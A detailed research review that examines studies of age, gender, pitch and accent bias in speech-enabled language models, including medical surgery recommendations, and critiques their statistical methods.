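The overall rates probably come from only some of the answers. All six audio rates under direct answering correspond to a whole number of cases out of 170, though only about one in six percentages with one decimal place does. This suggests that the rates count one answer per case, even though every voice read every case. Judging by the overall rate, Gemini 2.5 Flash recommended surgery more often in response to speech than to text (31.8% against 27.6%), but judging by the rates for young and old voices, it did so less often for both.

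### Other explanations for the age gap

The old recordings were about a quarter longer than the young ones, and Whisper's word error rate was higher for them (8.9% versus 6.1%), so the models may also have misheard old speakers more often. In the transcript condition, five of the six models recommended less surgery than they did for the original text. If transcription errors caused even part of that drop, more mishearing of old voices would produce a gap in the direction that Tam and Chen found, even if the models did not respond to age itself.

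A simple subtraction would help to separate the two:

gap due to sound = (old audio − young audio) − (old transcript − young transcript)

Tam and Chen report only one surgery rate per model for transcripts and do not divide it by age. Dividing it would show how much of the age gap could come from errors in the words rather than from the sound of the voice. If Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, recommended surgery five points less often for transcripts of old voices than for transcripts of young ones, errors in the words could account for five points of its 7.4-point gap, leaving 2.4 for the sound. This calculation assumes that Whisper's mistakes resemble the model's own. Anyone could make the comparison, because the released dataset has a transcript for every recording. *Almost Human, Except When It Matters* (Mangla, 2026) uses a similar control, comparing audio systems with a cascade whose language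 model never receives the sound.

The choice of speakers may also affect the results. Qwen2.5-Omni-3B recommended surgery for an average of 91.4% of recordings in the Expresso voices, which are all young, and 85.3% of those in the young voices from the age comparison. This difference of about six points is half the gap between young and old voices. The comparison is rough because the Expresso speakers came from a different collection and were acting out a style, but it shows that rates can differ by several points between voices for reasons other than age.

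Tam and Chen report no repeat runs of the same recordings, so it is unknown how much their results would vary from run to run. The best available indication comes from *Does the Voice Matter?* (Michael, Ellis and colleagues, 2026), which tested how well audio language models detect frustration in 150 replies from patients on real clinical phone calls. Every test was run three times on identical recordings, at a setting that allows some randomness. The standard deviation of accuracy across runs ranged from 0.4 to 4.4 percentage points, and in the worst case, an open model's best and worst runs were 8.7 points apart. Averaging over several voices, as in the surgery experiment, should reduce this noise, but it still has to be measured before gaps of two or three points can be treated as speaker effects.

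Fisher's test does not account for these problems. If six old speakers each read 170 cases, it treats the 1,020 answers as independent, although only six people recorded the cases. A permutation test that reassigns whole speakers between the groups would avoid this mistake. There are 924 ways to divide 12 speakers into two groups of six, so the lowest possible p-value would be 2/924, or about 0.002. The design could have given a convincing result, but Tam and Chen do not publish a rate for each speaker. The code page lists a case number, patient description, diagnosis, audio and transcript for each recording, but nothing that identifies the speaker, so outsiders would find it harder to reanalyze the data. Michael and colleagues faced a similar problem because several replies came from the same call. For their larger dataset, they resampled whole calls instead of single replies.

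### Whether the models recognised age

Models could use age as a proxy for frailty only if they can tell an old voice from a young one. Tam and Chen tested this beforehand and write that accuracy ranged from 32.6% to 85.7%, but their table shows a range of 57.4% to 66.1% for the five models that gave usable answers. A model that called everyone young would be right for half of the 12 Common Voice speakers, or for 62.5% if the test also included the four Expresso speakers.

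GPT-4o-mini scored 0% for age, gender and emotion. Guessing between male and female would be right about half the time, so the model must have given no usable answer, possibly because GPT-4o's audio models tend to refuse to infer a speaker's gender.

Ambilduke and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Omni correctly labelled the age group of 92.9% of young voices but only 27.6% of elderly ones. DeSTA2.5 correctly labelled 93.8% and 10.5%. Both models labelled most elderly speakers as young. These tests used different synthetic voices from the surgery experiment, and a model might react to a slow, rough voice without being able to identify the speaker's age. But the results make it doubtful that Qwen2.5-Omni-3B recommended less surgery because it had classified the patient as old. A reaction to pace, recording quality or misheard words would explain the gap equally well.

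### Male and female voices

All the models except GPT-4o-mini identified the speaker's gender correctly at least 96% of the time. Under direct answering, the gender gaps in surgery recommendations were mostly small, but DeSTA2.5's was large. Tam and Chen's results table shows that it recommended surgery for 93.5% of male voices and 83.7% of female voices, while their text gives 92.5% and 84.5%. The gap is either 9.8 or 8.0 percentage points, and the first figure is larger than every age gap except Qwen2.5-Omni-3B's.

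The direction of the difference is also notable because a model that drew on the legitimate reasons for women to have more surgery, such as gallbladder inflammation, should have recommended surgery more often for female voices.

When the models gave a diagnosis first, no gender gap was larger than 2.0 points and none was statistically significant. The average gap fell from 2.8 points to 0.9. Tam and Chen conclude that reasoning "eliminated gender bias across all models". The drop is encouraging, but a non-significant result doesn't show that a difference is zero. DeSTA2.5's rates were still 20.9% for male voices and 18.9% for female voices. If ten voices of each gender read all 170 cases and every answer was independent, which is a generous assumption, the 95% confidence interval for that gap would run from about 0.7 points higher for female voices to 4.7 points higher for male voices. Treating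 each speaker, rather than each answer, as the unit of analysis would probably widen the interval.

The rates can also be equal when the advice to individual patients changes with the gender of the voice, because changes in opposite directions cancel out. Tam and Chen do not report how often a patient's advice changed.

The surgery rates are another sign that the age and gender results come from different recordings. With a diagnosis first, GPT-4o-mini recommended surgery for 5.0% of male voices and 5.0% of female voices, but for 8.4% of young voices and 5.4% of old ones. One set of recordings could not produce all four rates, because its overall rate would be 5.0% by gender but at least 5.4% by age. Tam and Chen also list 16 voices by age and 20 by gender, without explaining the four extra.

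### Emotional expression

The emotion test is better controlled than the age test in one respect. The same four speakers recorded all six styles, so a difference between sad and happy recordings can't come from comparing different people.

Most models showed little difference between emotional styles. Gemini 2.0 Flash recommended surgery for 1.8% of happy recordings and between 0.3% and 0.8% of the others, a difference Tam and Chen report as significant. With 680 recordings in each style, that is about 12 recommendations compared with two to five. DeSTA2.5 had a wider range, from 84.7% for happy voices to 92.5% for sad ones. Word error rates for those two styles were close, at 5.1% and 5.6%, so mishearing probably doesn't explain the difference.

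DeSTA2.5 was also the only model that could recognise the styles to any useful degree, with 40.5% accuracy. Random guessing among the six styles would give 16.7%, and the other models scored between 0% and 17.0%. Tam and Chen sensibly caution that a model which cannot identify an emotion may only look unaffected by it. The pattern in DeSTA2.5 is worth following up, since a doctor might also take a distressed patient's symptoms more seriously, but the evidence is weak because the experiment had four speakers and no repeat runs.

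Tam and Chen state in their abstract that they did not detect an effect of emotion because recognition was so poor, but they write in their conclusion that emotional expression further amplified the biases. The results support the abstract. All the emotional recordings use young speakers, so the experiment can't show whether emotion makes an age gap larger.

Tam and Chen did not vary accent, so the experiment cannot show whether accent affects the recommendations. They also did not vary pitch on its own. The young and old voices differed in pace and probably also in pitch and voice quality, and any of these could cause a gap between the groups.

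### The published version and newer models

The study later appeared at ICASSP 2026, a signal-processing conference, under the title *When Voice Matters*. On the code page, Tam and Chen repeat the original abstract's main figures: changes of up to 35% between text and audio, 80% fewer recommendations from one model, and age gaps of up to 12%. The page also has scripts for experiments that the paper leaves out. Two of them give the model the recording with a written description of the voice, either a correct one or the model's own guess. Comparing these with plain audio would help show whether recognising a patient's age changes the advice. The code can also run Qwen3-Omni and Mistral's Voxtral, but the page gives no results for them.

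There seems to be no replication on the leading models of 2026, and related tests suggest that the original figures may not apply to them. In tests by Ambilduke and colleagues, Qwen3-Omni correctly labelled 88.1% of elderly voices, compared with 27.6% for its predecessor, so an age gap in its recommendations would be easier to attribute to perceived age. There may be no such gap, because Qwen3-Omni showed little age stereotyping when the voice was its only clue. When a written label also gave the speaker's age, it chose the stereotype for elderly speakers 85.3% of the time, more than any other model tested.

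Google's models changed in the opposite direction. When Michael and colleagues asked models to pay attention to how patients spoke, Gemini 2.5 Flash detected nine of 39 frustrated one-word replies, and the newer Gemini 3.8 Flash detected four. The newer model was also less accurate with audio than with transcripts. Michael and colleagues recommend measuring a system again whenever its underlying model changes, and the same advice applies to the age gap found in Gemini 2.5 Flash.

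Mangla tested 28 current systems on 183 scenarios, mostly outside medicine, in which the words stay the same but a change in the sound changes the correct action. Of the 23 systems that could also take text, only 11 improved their choices with audio by more than a cascade did. Many current systems may therefore make too little use of a voice for it to affect their recommendations much, although a system that misses useful cues can still be affected by irrelevant ones.

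*Probing Warmth-Mediated Harm in Speech-Enabled LLMs for Mental-Health Conversations* (2026) provides some limited newer evidence on the difference between text and speech, from a test in which a speech-enabled model answered medical exam questions in both. The loss of accuracy with audio was small compared with the other effects in the study. However, exam questions have a correct answer, and a model could keep its exam score while becoming more reluctant to recommend surgery.

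Newer models would also need a more realistic test. In the surgery experiment, a patient speaks without interruption for more than half a minute. Michael and colleagues analysed more than 2,000 real follow-up calls between an automated voice agent and eye patients, and found that about 59% of the patients' turns were only one or two words long. An answer like "yes" or "fine" gives a model far fewer words to interpret, so the sound of the voice could matter more than it did in *MedVoiceBias*.

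## Pitch and perceived gender

Tam and Chen compared male and female voices but did not vary pitch separately. Holtermann, Bui and colleagues (2026) compared male and female voices and also varied pitch separately in *Greater accessibility can amplify discrimination in generative AI*, a large study of gender stereotyping. Because they asked models about speakers' personalities and jobs rather than medicine, their results can show that a voice changes how a model describes a person, but not that it changes the advice a patient gets.

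### Choosing a word for the speaker

The researchers collected 1,370 recordings of everyday speech, averaging about 12 seconds. Of these, 500 came from speakers with British accents, 470 from an archive in which everyone reads the same text, and 400 from speech synthesis. Each recording of a man had a counterpart of similar length in which a woman of similar age and accent said the same words.

The researchers gave each recording to eight models and asked which of two terms best described the speaker. They used 12 pairs of adjectives, such as "logical" and "emotional", and 12 pairs of jobs, such as "lawyer" and "legal assistant". With three wordings of each question, every model gave 49,320 answers about adjectives and as many about jobs. The researchers used US labour statistics to pair the occupations with the highest and lowest shares of women in each field. The healthcare pair was dental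 hygienist and emergency medical technician.

Holtermann and colleagues summarised the answers with a log odds ratio. For example, a model might choose between "lawyer" and "legal assistant" 100 times for women's voices and 100 times for men's.

| | "Legal assistant" | "Lawyer" |
|---|---|---|
| Women's voices | 65 | 35 |
| Men's voices | 50 | 50 |

The odds of "legal assistant" are 65 to 35 for women, or 1.86, and 50 to 50 for men, or 1. Dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of 1.86, and its natural logarithm is 0.62. In one step:

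log odds ratio = ln[(65 × 50) / (35 × 50)] = 0.62

The top line multiplies the two counts that fit the stereotype, and the bottom line multiplies the two that go against it. A positive result means the choices follow the stereotype, and zero means the speaker's gender made no difference on average. A model that chose "legal assistant" 80 times for each group would score zero, because a general preference for one term cancels out. This is useful because some models had strong preferences regardless of who was speaking. Llama-Omni, for example, chose the female-stereotyped adjective about two thirds of the time for both low and high voices.

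The table gives the log odds ratios for voices. For the four models with a published comparison, it also gives scores from a written version of the test that used a name instead of a voice.

| Model | Jobs: voice | Jobs: name | Adjectives: voice | Adjectives: name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.63 | 0.23 | 0.34 | 0.09 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.37 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| Qwen2-Audio | 0.32 | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0.14 |
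| GPT-4o Audio | 0.09 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| MERaLiON-1 | 0.08 | – | 0.08 | – |
| MERaLiON-2 | 0.04 | – | 0.01 | – |
| Voxtral | 0.03 | – | −0.04 | – |
| Llama-Omni | 0.02 | – | −0.01 | – |

Gemini 2.5 Pro stereotyped the most, and its score for jobs is almost the same as the score in the invented example. The first five models in the table scored significantly above zero for both jobs and adjectives. The significance tests assume that all 49,320 answers are independent, but each recording produced 36 of them, and the synthetic recordings came from a small set of voices. The large scores would probably still be significant if the tests counted speakers instead of answers, but the scores below 0.1 might not be.

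The question also encourages stereotyping. The model has to choose between two jobs for the speaker, but the 12 seconds of chat it hears contain no information about their work. Gender is almost the only clue it has, and women do hold a larger share of legal assistant jobs, so a model that follows the statistics is guessing because it has to. This defence is weaker for the adjectives, because there are no similar figures for traits such as being logical. A patient describing abdominal pain, by contrast, gives the model plenty of relevant information.

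### Voices and names

For the written version, Holtermann and colleagues put a popular American male or female name in front of a transcript of each recording. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score for jobs was 0.63 with voices and 0.23 with names. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen2-Audio also stereotyped more in response to voices, but for jobs GPT-4o Audio stereotyped more in response to names, scoring 0.09 with voices and 0.40 with names.

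The researchers conclude that voice input amplifies bias by an average of 0.14 for adjectives and 0.11 for jobs, but in their results the averages are 0.11 for adjectives and 0.14 for jobs. The average for jobs combines three increases with a large decrease for GPT-4o Audio, and would be 0.29 without that model.

A name and a voice may not be equally strong cues, though, because the name appears once, at the start, while the voice lasts for the whole recording. In their test of stereotypical continuations, Ambilduke and colleagues used a stronger written cue, a label stating the speaker's gender. Their published percentages for eight open models convert to log odds ratios of −0.01 to 0.30 when the voice was the only clue to gender, and 0.21 to 1.24 when the models received a transcript and a written label. The label had a larger effect than the voice in every model.

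So a voice may produce more stereotyping than a name but less than an explicit gender label. The label is probably the better comparison for medicine, since a written case usually gives the patient's sex.

### Recognising gender and using it

Holtermann and colleagues also asked the models to name each speaker's gender. Gemini 2.5 Pro was right 99% of the time, Voxtral 53.5% and Llama-Omni 36%. Guessing would be right half the time, so Llama-Omni probably often gave no usable answer. The models that recognised gender well had much higher log odds ratios than the others, and the researchers argue that the ability to detect gender drives the discrimination.

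This is plausible, but the comparison covers only seven models, and the ones that recognised gender best also tended to be larger and more capable. Those models may instead have been better at following the instructions, or have learned the stereotypes more thoroughly.

Ambilduke and colleagues' results give the idea some support. Four of the models they tested named the speaker's gender correctly more than 95% of the time, and their log odds ratios for voice were 0.30, 0.16, 0.11 and 0.04. The other four scored between −0.01 and 0.06. The margin of error on each score is at least 0.2, so only the highest, for MOSS-Audio, is clearly above zero. Audio Flamingo Next recognised gender almost perfectly but scored 0.04. Recognising gender may be necessary for strong stereotyping by voice, but it does not seem sufficient.

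The comparison of seven models excludes GPT-4o Audio because it consistently declined to name a speaker's gender. It declined because OpenAI had trained it to refuse questions that a voice can't answer, such as how intelligent the speaker is, and to hedge on traits that a voice might reveal, such as gender, according to the *GPT-4o System Card* (quoted in Willison, 2024, *8th August 2024*). The model still scored slightly above zero for stereotyping in both voice tests, so a safeguard on what a model states about a speaker does not necessarily stop the voice from influencing its other answers.

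The refusals also depend on how the question is worded. When Liu, Mitra and colleagues (2026) asked for the speaker's gender in one word in *Voice or Stereotype?*, GPT-4o's audio model usually answered. They had synthetic male and female voices read passages on topics that people associate with men, women or neither. The model misidentified the speaker's gender only 2% of the time when the topic matched the voice, but did so in every English recording where the topic was associated with the other gender. Gemini 2.5 Live was wrong on 20% of those mismatched recordings.

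There were only 20 such recordings in English, with one male and one female voice, but they show that the words can outweigh the voice when a model judges gender. Holtermann and colleagues used everyday speech with no particular topic, which leaves more room for the voice to matter. The voice may matter less when patients describe symptoms, which may have their own gender associations.

Holtermann and colleagues asked 1,000 Americans, half of them aged 60 or over, how they would react if a chatbot inferred traits such as gender or age from their voice and adjusted its responses. Overall, 43.6% said they would avoid voice input. Strong objections were more common among people who had never used a chatbot (42.8%) than among daily users (8.3%). Women were more reluctant than men, and younger people were more reluctant than older people. However, 34% of all respondents said they would use chatbots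 more if they could speak to them. The survey did not ask about medical advice, where people may want their age and sex taken into account.

### Lowering high voices

Holtermann and colleagues sorted the recordings into eight equal groups by pitch, regardless of the speaker's gender. The lowest group ran from 84 to 104 hertz and the highest from 208 to 515. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the female-stereotyped job for 49.9% of recordings in the lowest group and 68.2% in the highest, a difference of 18.3 percentage points. The other seven models also chose these jobs more often for the highest group, by between 2.6 and 10.6 points.

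Comparing the lowest-pitched voices with the highest does not isolate pitch, because the lowest group must be almost all men and the highest almost all women, and men's and women's voices also differ in resonance. Sorting by pitch also breaks up the matched pairs, so the two groups might contain different sentences. That might explain why Voxtral chose female-stereotyped adjectives four points more often for the highest voices than for the lowest, even though its log odds ratio for adjectives was slightly negative.

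The second step was an experiment in which the researchers used software to lower the pitch of the highest group's voices in stages, from a median of 219 hertz towards 99 hertz, the median of the lowest group. The full change is nearly 14 semitones, or more than an octave. They used 16 stages for the open models and, to save money, four for the others. At each stage they repeated the adjective questions but not the questions about jobs.

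All eight models chose female-stereotyped adjectives less often as the voices were lowered. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose them for 61.2% of the original high voices and 47.1% of the lowered ones, close to the 46.6% for naturally low voices. The speakers and their words had not changed, so the difference must come from the sound, which makes this the study's strongest evidence that the voice itself affects the answers.

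For each model, Holtermann and colleagues picked the stage of pitch reduction at which the answers came closest to those for naturally low voices, then tested whether the two sets of answers still differed. They found no significant difference in any model, but choosing the closest match beforehand makes that result very likely, so it is weak evidence of a close match. On average, the closest match came after about 81% of the full reduction.

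The pitch-shifting software itself also affected how often the models chose female-stereotyped adjectives, even when the shift was too small for a listener to notice. Gemini 2.5 Flash chose them for 25.2% of the low voices in the original recordings and 34.2% in the processed ones. That nine-point change is larger than the 7.9-point gap between the original low and high voices. To account for this, the researchers applied a tiny shift to both groups and used the results as a new baseline. This makes the comparison fairer, but such a large side effect is a problem for their suggestion that pitch shifting could reduce bias.

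The experiment's software moved every frequency in the recording, so it changed the resonances of the throat and mouth as well as the pitch. A lowered voice therefore also sounds as if it comes from a larger person. Boidron and colleagues shifted both features together in their study of emergency dispatchers, but by only one semitone in each direction.

Holtermann and colleagues take the gradual change in the answers as a sign that the bias follows pitch continuously rather than depending on whether a model classes the speaker as male or female. But the models also classed fewer of the voices as female at each stage. If each voice switched from "female" to "male" at a different point, the average would fall smoothly even if the answers for each voice changed abruptly. Comparing high-voiced women with low-voiced women would help to separate the two explanations. Women's voices tend to become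 lower with age, so if models respond to pitch itself, the answers a woman receives could change as she gets older, even if the models still class her as female.

### From multiple choice to longer answers

Earlier research found much less gender bias. *Spoken Stereoset* (Lin, Chen and Lee, 2024) describes itself as the first dataset for measuring social bias in audio language models. In one item, a voice says "We were seated at the bar", and the model chooses between a continuation about whiskey and politics, one about Cosmopolitans and fashion, and an irrelevant one about a backpack. The bias score is the percentage of relevant choices that are stereotypical, so 50 means no bias. Four models of the time scored between 48.7 and 52.3 for gender.

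Lin, Chen and Lee suggest that the models had trained mainly on tasks such as transcription and could not interpret a speaker's characteristics well. This is consistent with the later study, where the models that recognised gender poorly had near-zero scores. One of the four models, LTU-AS, may also have had trouble with the task itself, since it chose a relevant continuation only 60% of the time, compared with 67% expected from random choice.

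The gap between the two studies is also smaller than it seems, because they use different scales. A score of 52.3 on the older scale corresponds to a log odds ratio of roughly 0.18, slightly higher than Gemini 2.5 Flash's result for adjectives. Gemini 2.5 Pro's 0.34 for adjectives would be about 54 on the older scale.

Multiple-choice scores may not predict what a model does in other tasks. In *Do Bias Benchmarks Generalise?*, Bokkahalli Satish, Henter and Székely (2025) trained three models to prefer stereotypical, anti-stereotypical or neutral answers on one test and then gave them another. The two tests were *Spoken Stereoset* and a new one in which the model has to say, for example, who was late when a nurse and a doctor spoke by phone "because he was late".

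After anti-stereotypical training on *Spoken Stereoset*, Qwen2-Audio gave the intended answer on that test at least 99% of the time. After the same kind of training on the new test, its rate of anti-stereotypical choices on *Spoken Stereoset* rose from 50.4% to 59.3% for male voices but fell from 42.7% to 41.3% for female voices.

The researchers then had the models answer 20 synthetic voices, in about 100 words each time, in four situations: therapy, career advice, a decision on promotion and a bedtime story. Another language model rated the answers for qualities such as emotional support and the status of the suggested job. Training against stereotypes improved some ratings, left others unchanged and moved some in the wrong direction. Even after it, models sometimes suggested nursing to female voices and healthcare leadership jobs to male ones.

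This experiment tested whether a trained habit carries over, not whether a model's ordinary score predicts its behaviour. A model can learn to pick a certain kind of option without learning to write differently. Models that score high without special training might still give more stereotyped advice, but these results provide no way to convert a log odds ratio into an expected difference in medical recommendations.

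Stereotypes do appear in some longer answers. Holtermann and colleagues gave models two recordings of the same words, one by a woman and one by a man, and asked for a short profile of each speaker. Gemini 2.5 Pro used "analytical" and "authoritative" far more often for the men, and "engaging" and "collaborative" for the women. In one scenario, the models had to decide which of two married speakers should lead a workshop on a home-related topic and which should lead one on a professional topic. Gemini 2.5 Flash made the stereotypical choice about three times as often as the reverse.

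The paired design makes gender hard to ignore, because it is the most obvious difference between two people who say the same thing. A patient's recording, by contrast, is presented alone, and the model also has symptoms to consider. This was the case in Tam and Chen's experiment, where most of the gender gaps were small.

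## Accent

An accent can change a model's advice in two ways. The model may misrecognize the words and respond to something the patient never said, or it may recognize every word correctly and still respond differently because of how the patient sounds. Better speech recognition would solve only the first problem. Researchers have measured both effects outside medicine, and recognition errors in simulated clinical speech. A search of recent preprints found no test that changed a patient's accent while keeping the medical content fixed.

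### Mishearing the words

In 2020, Koenecke and colleagues reported that five commercial speech recognisers had an average word error rate of 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. *TRIDENT* (Galbraith, Sutherland and Morgan, 2025) attributes the gap to the part of the software that interprets sounds, rather than the part that predicts likely words. Those recognisers are long out of date, but Axios' *AI can't hear everyone equally* (2025) reports that major systems still make far more errors for Black speakers. It warns that these errors can enter clinical records, because some doctors now use software that listens during visits.

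Some kinds of speech cause much larger problems. Galbraith and colleagues cite a test in which OpenAI's Whisper Large had a word error rate of 89% on Jamaican Patois, compared with less than 5% for standard English. Training a smaller version of Whisper on Patois brought the rate down to 30%. Patois has its own vocabulary and grammar, so these figures reflect more than accent. The researchers who ran the test also fitted a formula for the error rate:

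word error rate = 158.06 × M^(−0.255) × D^(−0.269)

where M is the size of the model and D is the amount of training data. Galbraith and colleagues conclude that more data helps more than a larger model, but the two exponents are nearly equal. Doubling the data would cut errors by about 17%, and doubling the size of the model would cut them by about 16%.

Many Caribbean speakers move between Patois and standard English, and stress tends to push them towards Patois. A speech recogniser may therefore do worst when a caller is most frightened. TRIDENT, a design for emergency call centres, tries to use this by moving a call up the queue for a human dispatcher when the recogniser has low confidence and the caller sounds distressed. The idea is sensible, but it has not yet been tested on real emergency calls, and a bad phone line could also lower the recogniser's confidence.

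*TriageSim* (Srirag, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) provides more recent figures for clinical conversations. The researchers had language models play nurses and patients in an emergency department, then used voice cloning to turn the conversations into speech with four accents. Whisper's word error rate for the patients was 19.4% with Middle Eastern accents, 16.7% with Indian, 14.2% with Australian and 13.2% with Chinese. Whisper made slightly more errors with Australian accents than with Chinese ones, so these results don't show a simple disadvantage for people who learned English later in life.

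Many of the errors were harmless, such as "ten" written as "10" or a hesitation written as "a". Australian slang also caused some errors, such as "righto" written as "rito". But in one conversation with a Chinese-accented patient, Whisper wrote "four" instead of "fall", which could matter more than all the other errors if a fall is the reason for the visit.

A language model might correct such transcription mistakes from context. *The Multicultural Medical Assistant* (2025) examined this for English-language medical conversations from different countries, using only the transcripts. A model given only the text can't check the recording to tell whether a patient said "four" or "fall". The study also left out local languages and conversations that mix languages, both common in multilingual clinics.

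Some audio language models transcribe different accents about equally well. In *The Voice Behind the Words*, the non-medical study that used six English accents, Bokkahalli Satish and colleagues asked three models to transcribe the spoken questions. OmniVinci and Qwen3-Omni had word error rates between 5.8% and 9.1% for every accent. Both made the fewest errors with the Eastern European voices and the most with the southern British ones. The recordings were short, clean and synthetic, though, and a frightened patient on a phone would be harder to transcribe.

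Failures to understand an accent can also be insulting. In the companion study, *From Seeing it to Experiencing it*, Bokkahalli Satish and colleagues picked out potentially concerning replies and played them to participants. In at least one, the model asked a speaker with a foreign accent to repeat the question in English, although it was already in English. One participant, who had understood the speaker easily, said that such a failure could be dangerous if it stopped someone from reporting a problem. Because the researchers chose the replies by hand, the study can't show how often this happens.

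### Comprehension in two commercial models

Shamsaie and Modarressi built a synthetic speech corpus called TRIAD to separate what a person says from who says it. It has 120 sentences on everyday topics, each eight to 25 words long, spoken in 24 voices and ten styles. The voices combine two genders, three age bands and four accents, so each accent has six voices. Shamsaie and Modarressi generated the speech with Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash TTS, checked it with a recogniser, and regenerated the 3.1% of recordings in which more than 5% of the words came out wrong. People also listened to a sample of the recordings, and agreement on gender, age band and accent was good.

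The researchers then asked two commercial models a comprehension question about each sentence. They used all 24 voices and four of the styles, for 11,520 trials per model. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Accent | gpt-realtime-2 | gemini-3.1-flash-live |
|---|---|---|
| General American | 93.8 | 94.6 |
| Indian English | 91.2 | 92.5 |
| Spanish-accented | 89.6 | 91.2 |
| Mandarin-accented | 88.1 | 89.8 |

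Both models made about 1.9 times as many errors with the Mandarin-accented voices as with the General American voices, a gap of 5.7 percentage points for OpenAI's model and 4.8 for Google's. A permutation test that kept each voice's answers together gave p-values below 0.001. The gaps between age bands were smaller, at 3.2 and 2.5 points.

Even a modest gap per fact could affect many patients, because errors could add up over a longer description. Suppose a recommendation depends on five facts, and the model understands each one as reliably as gpt-realtime-2 answered these questions. If the errors are independent, the model gets all five right 73% of the time for a General American voice (0.938⁵) and 53% of the time for a Mandarin-accented voice (0.881⁵). Errors probably cluster in the same recordings, which would make the difference smaller, and medical speech may be easier or harder to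 understand than these sentences.

Speech recognition errors are the most obvious explanation, because the questions have fixed answers that depend on the words. But the researchers did not publish transcripts or recognition scores for the two commercial models, so a model could have recognized the words correctly and still given a less careful answer. They also marked answers by matching text, so a model could lose a point for a correct answer in unexpected words.

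OpenAI's model had at least as large an accent gap as Google's, so the gap can't be fully explained by Google's speech software suiting Google's own model. The software may still produce less clear speech when it imitates a Mandarin accent. To check how well the synthetic corpus reflects real life, Shamsaie and Modarressi compared group differences in TRIAD with those in 60 hours of real conversation and found a rank correlation of 0.86. This is reassuring, but the comparison used open audio encoders rather than the two commercial models. The paper's leakage theorem and its repair method, ORCA, apply to encoders whose internal states researchers can inspect.

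### Less helpful answers

*The Voice Behind the Words* comes closer to testing advice. Its 40 questions cover eight situations, including asking for a raise, reporting a safety problem and looking for somewhere to rent. The three models gave 2,880 answers. Bokkahalli Satish and colleagues had another language model, Gemini 3 Flash, judge the answers without telling it who had asked each question.

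The judge's helpfulness ratings, on a scale from 1 to 5, did not differ significantly between accents overall, but the differences were larger within some models. LFM2-Audio's average ratings for southern British and Eastern European voices were 0.59 points apart, while the largest gap for Qwen3-Omni was 0.14.

The judge then compared answers in pairs for a selection of the situations. The answers to Eastern European voices won 142 comparisons and lost 192, with the rest tied (p = 0.007), and they lost more often than they won against every other accent. Eastern European was the worst of six accents, and one of the six will always come last, so a cautious reader might multiply the p-value by six. That gives 0.042, just below the usual threshold of 0.05.

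People noticed larger differences. Eighteen raters read sets of four answers to the same question and picked the most and least helpful, again without knowing the speaker's accent. The researchers combined 420 of these choices into a "worth" for each accent, where

chance that answer A beats answer B = worth of A / (worth of A + worth of B)

| Accent | Worth |
|---|---|
| Indian English | 0.249 |
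| Mainstream US English | 0.202 |
| Latin American | 0.157 |
| Southern British | 0.152 |
| Chinese | 0.126 |
| Eastern European | 0.114 |

An answer to a US voice would beat an answer to an Eastern European one about 64% of the time. The Eastern European and Chinese voices both scored significantly below the US ones. When the judge model did a similar task with all six answers at once, the worths ranged only from 0.151 to 0.184, and no accent differed significantly from US English. The human test included more choices (420 compared with 238), which makes significance easier to reach, but its wider spread suggests that the raters also noticed differences that the judge model did not detect. A medical test that used a model as its judge could underestimate bias in the same way.

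Human raters liked the answers to Indian English voices best and ranked those to southern British voices fourth, so their ranking doesn't simply favour native speakers. The judge, however, gave its highest average rating to the answers for the southern British woman.

The models were nearly always polite, and 88% of the judge's comparisons for respectfulness were ties. The usual complaint about answers rated 1 or 2 was a lack of specific guidance. Their median length was 269 characters, compared with 517 for answers rated 4 or 5. The Eastern European woman's voice received 100 of these low-rated answers out of 240, and the southern British woman's received 60. In medicine, a model might similarly give one patient the advice to see a doctor if the pain gets worse, and give another a specific list of symptoms that need an ambulance. A test with yes-or-no answers, like the surgery experiment,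 would not detect that difference.

Mishearing probably doesn't explain the weaker answers that OmniVinci and Qwen3-Omni gave to Eastern European voices, since both models transcribed those voices best. Mishearing is harder to rule out for LFM2-Audio, whose word error rate was 57.4% for Eastern European voices and 15.1% for southern British ones. However, its error rate was highest for Indian English, the accent for which human raters preferred the answers. As noted earlier, the error rate also doesn't measure mishearing alone.

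The models could barely name the accents they were responding to. They were right in 35 of 180 attempts (19.4%), compared with 16.7% expected from guessing, because they answered "US English" 171 times. They never correctly identified an Eastern European, Chinese or Latin American accent. A model's failure to name an accent is therefore poor evidence that the accent has no effect on its answers. Alternatively, the models may have been responding to something else about the particular voices rather than to accent.

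The ratings give some support to that reading. The Eastern European woman's answers averaged 3.15 for helpfulness, but the man's averaged about 3.53, close to the 3.62 for the best-rated voice. Most of the disadvantage in the ratings comes from one cloned voice. In the pairwise comparisons, however, both voices did poorly, with the man's winning about 34% of the time and the woman's 29%.

The companion study used the same voices and got a different pattern with simpler measures. LFM2-Audio's answers to the Eastern European woman stayed closer to the topic than its answers to the man. But Bokkahalli Satish and colleagues found that they were also 18 words shorter on average. An experimenter could conclude that she got better or worse service, depending on the measure.

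### Open-ended tasks

*VIBE* uses recordings of real people, which avoids the problem of cloned voices. Lin and colleagues gave 12 models five tasks: suggest three hobbies for the speaker, write a story about an imaginary person, cast the speaker in a film, profile the speaker as a customer in a luxury shop, and assess the speaker as a job candidate. Another model extracted details such as the person's occupation or budget from each answer, and a human who checked 2,280 of these details agreed with 97.2% of them.

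The bias score measures how much a model's answers differ between groups. If a model suggests cooking to 60% of women and hiking to 40%, but cooking to 30% of men and hiking to 70%, the score is 30, because 30% of the women's suggestions would have to change to match the men's. The score ranges from 0, when the groups get the same mix of answers, to 100, when their answers don't overlap. With more than two groups, the researchers compare each group with the average and rescale the result to the same range.

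The gender comparison used recordings of 91 actors reading the same 12 sentences. The accent comparison used recordings of 406 people with six first languages, who each read the same paragraph once. It also used the 24 speakers described earlier. The table gives the average score across the 12 models, followed by the number of models with a statistically significant difference.

| Task | Gender | Accent (406 speakers) | Accent (24 speakers) |
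|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbies | 14.0 (12) | 12.3 (6) | 8.3 (7) |
| Story | 12.1 (12) | 9.9 (6) | 6.0 (7) |
| Luxury shop | 10.6 (12) | 11.7 (3) | 6.3 (8) |
| Film casting | 6.1 (12) | 8.3 (3) | 4.6 (9) |
| Job candidate | 1.9 (5) | 2.3 (1) | 2.0 (7) |

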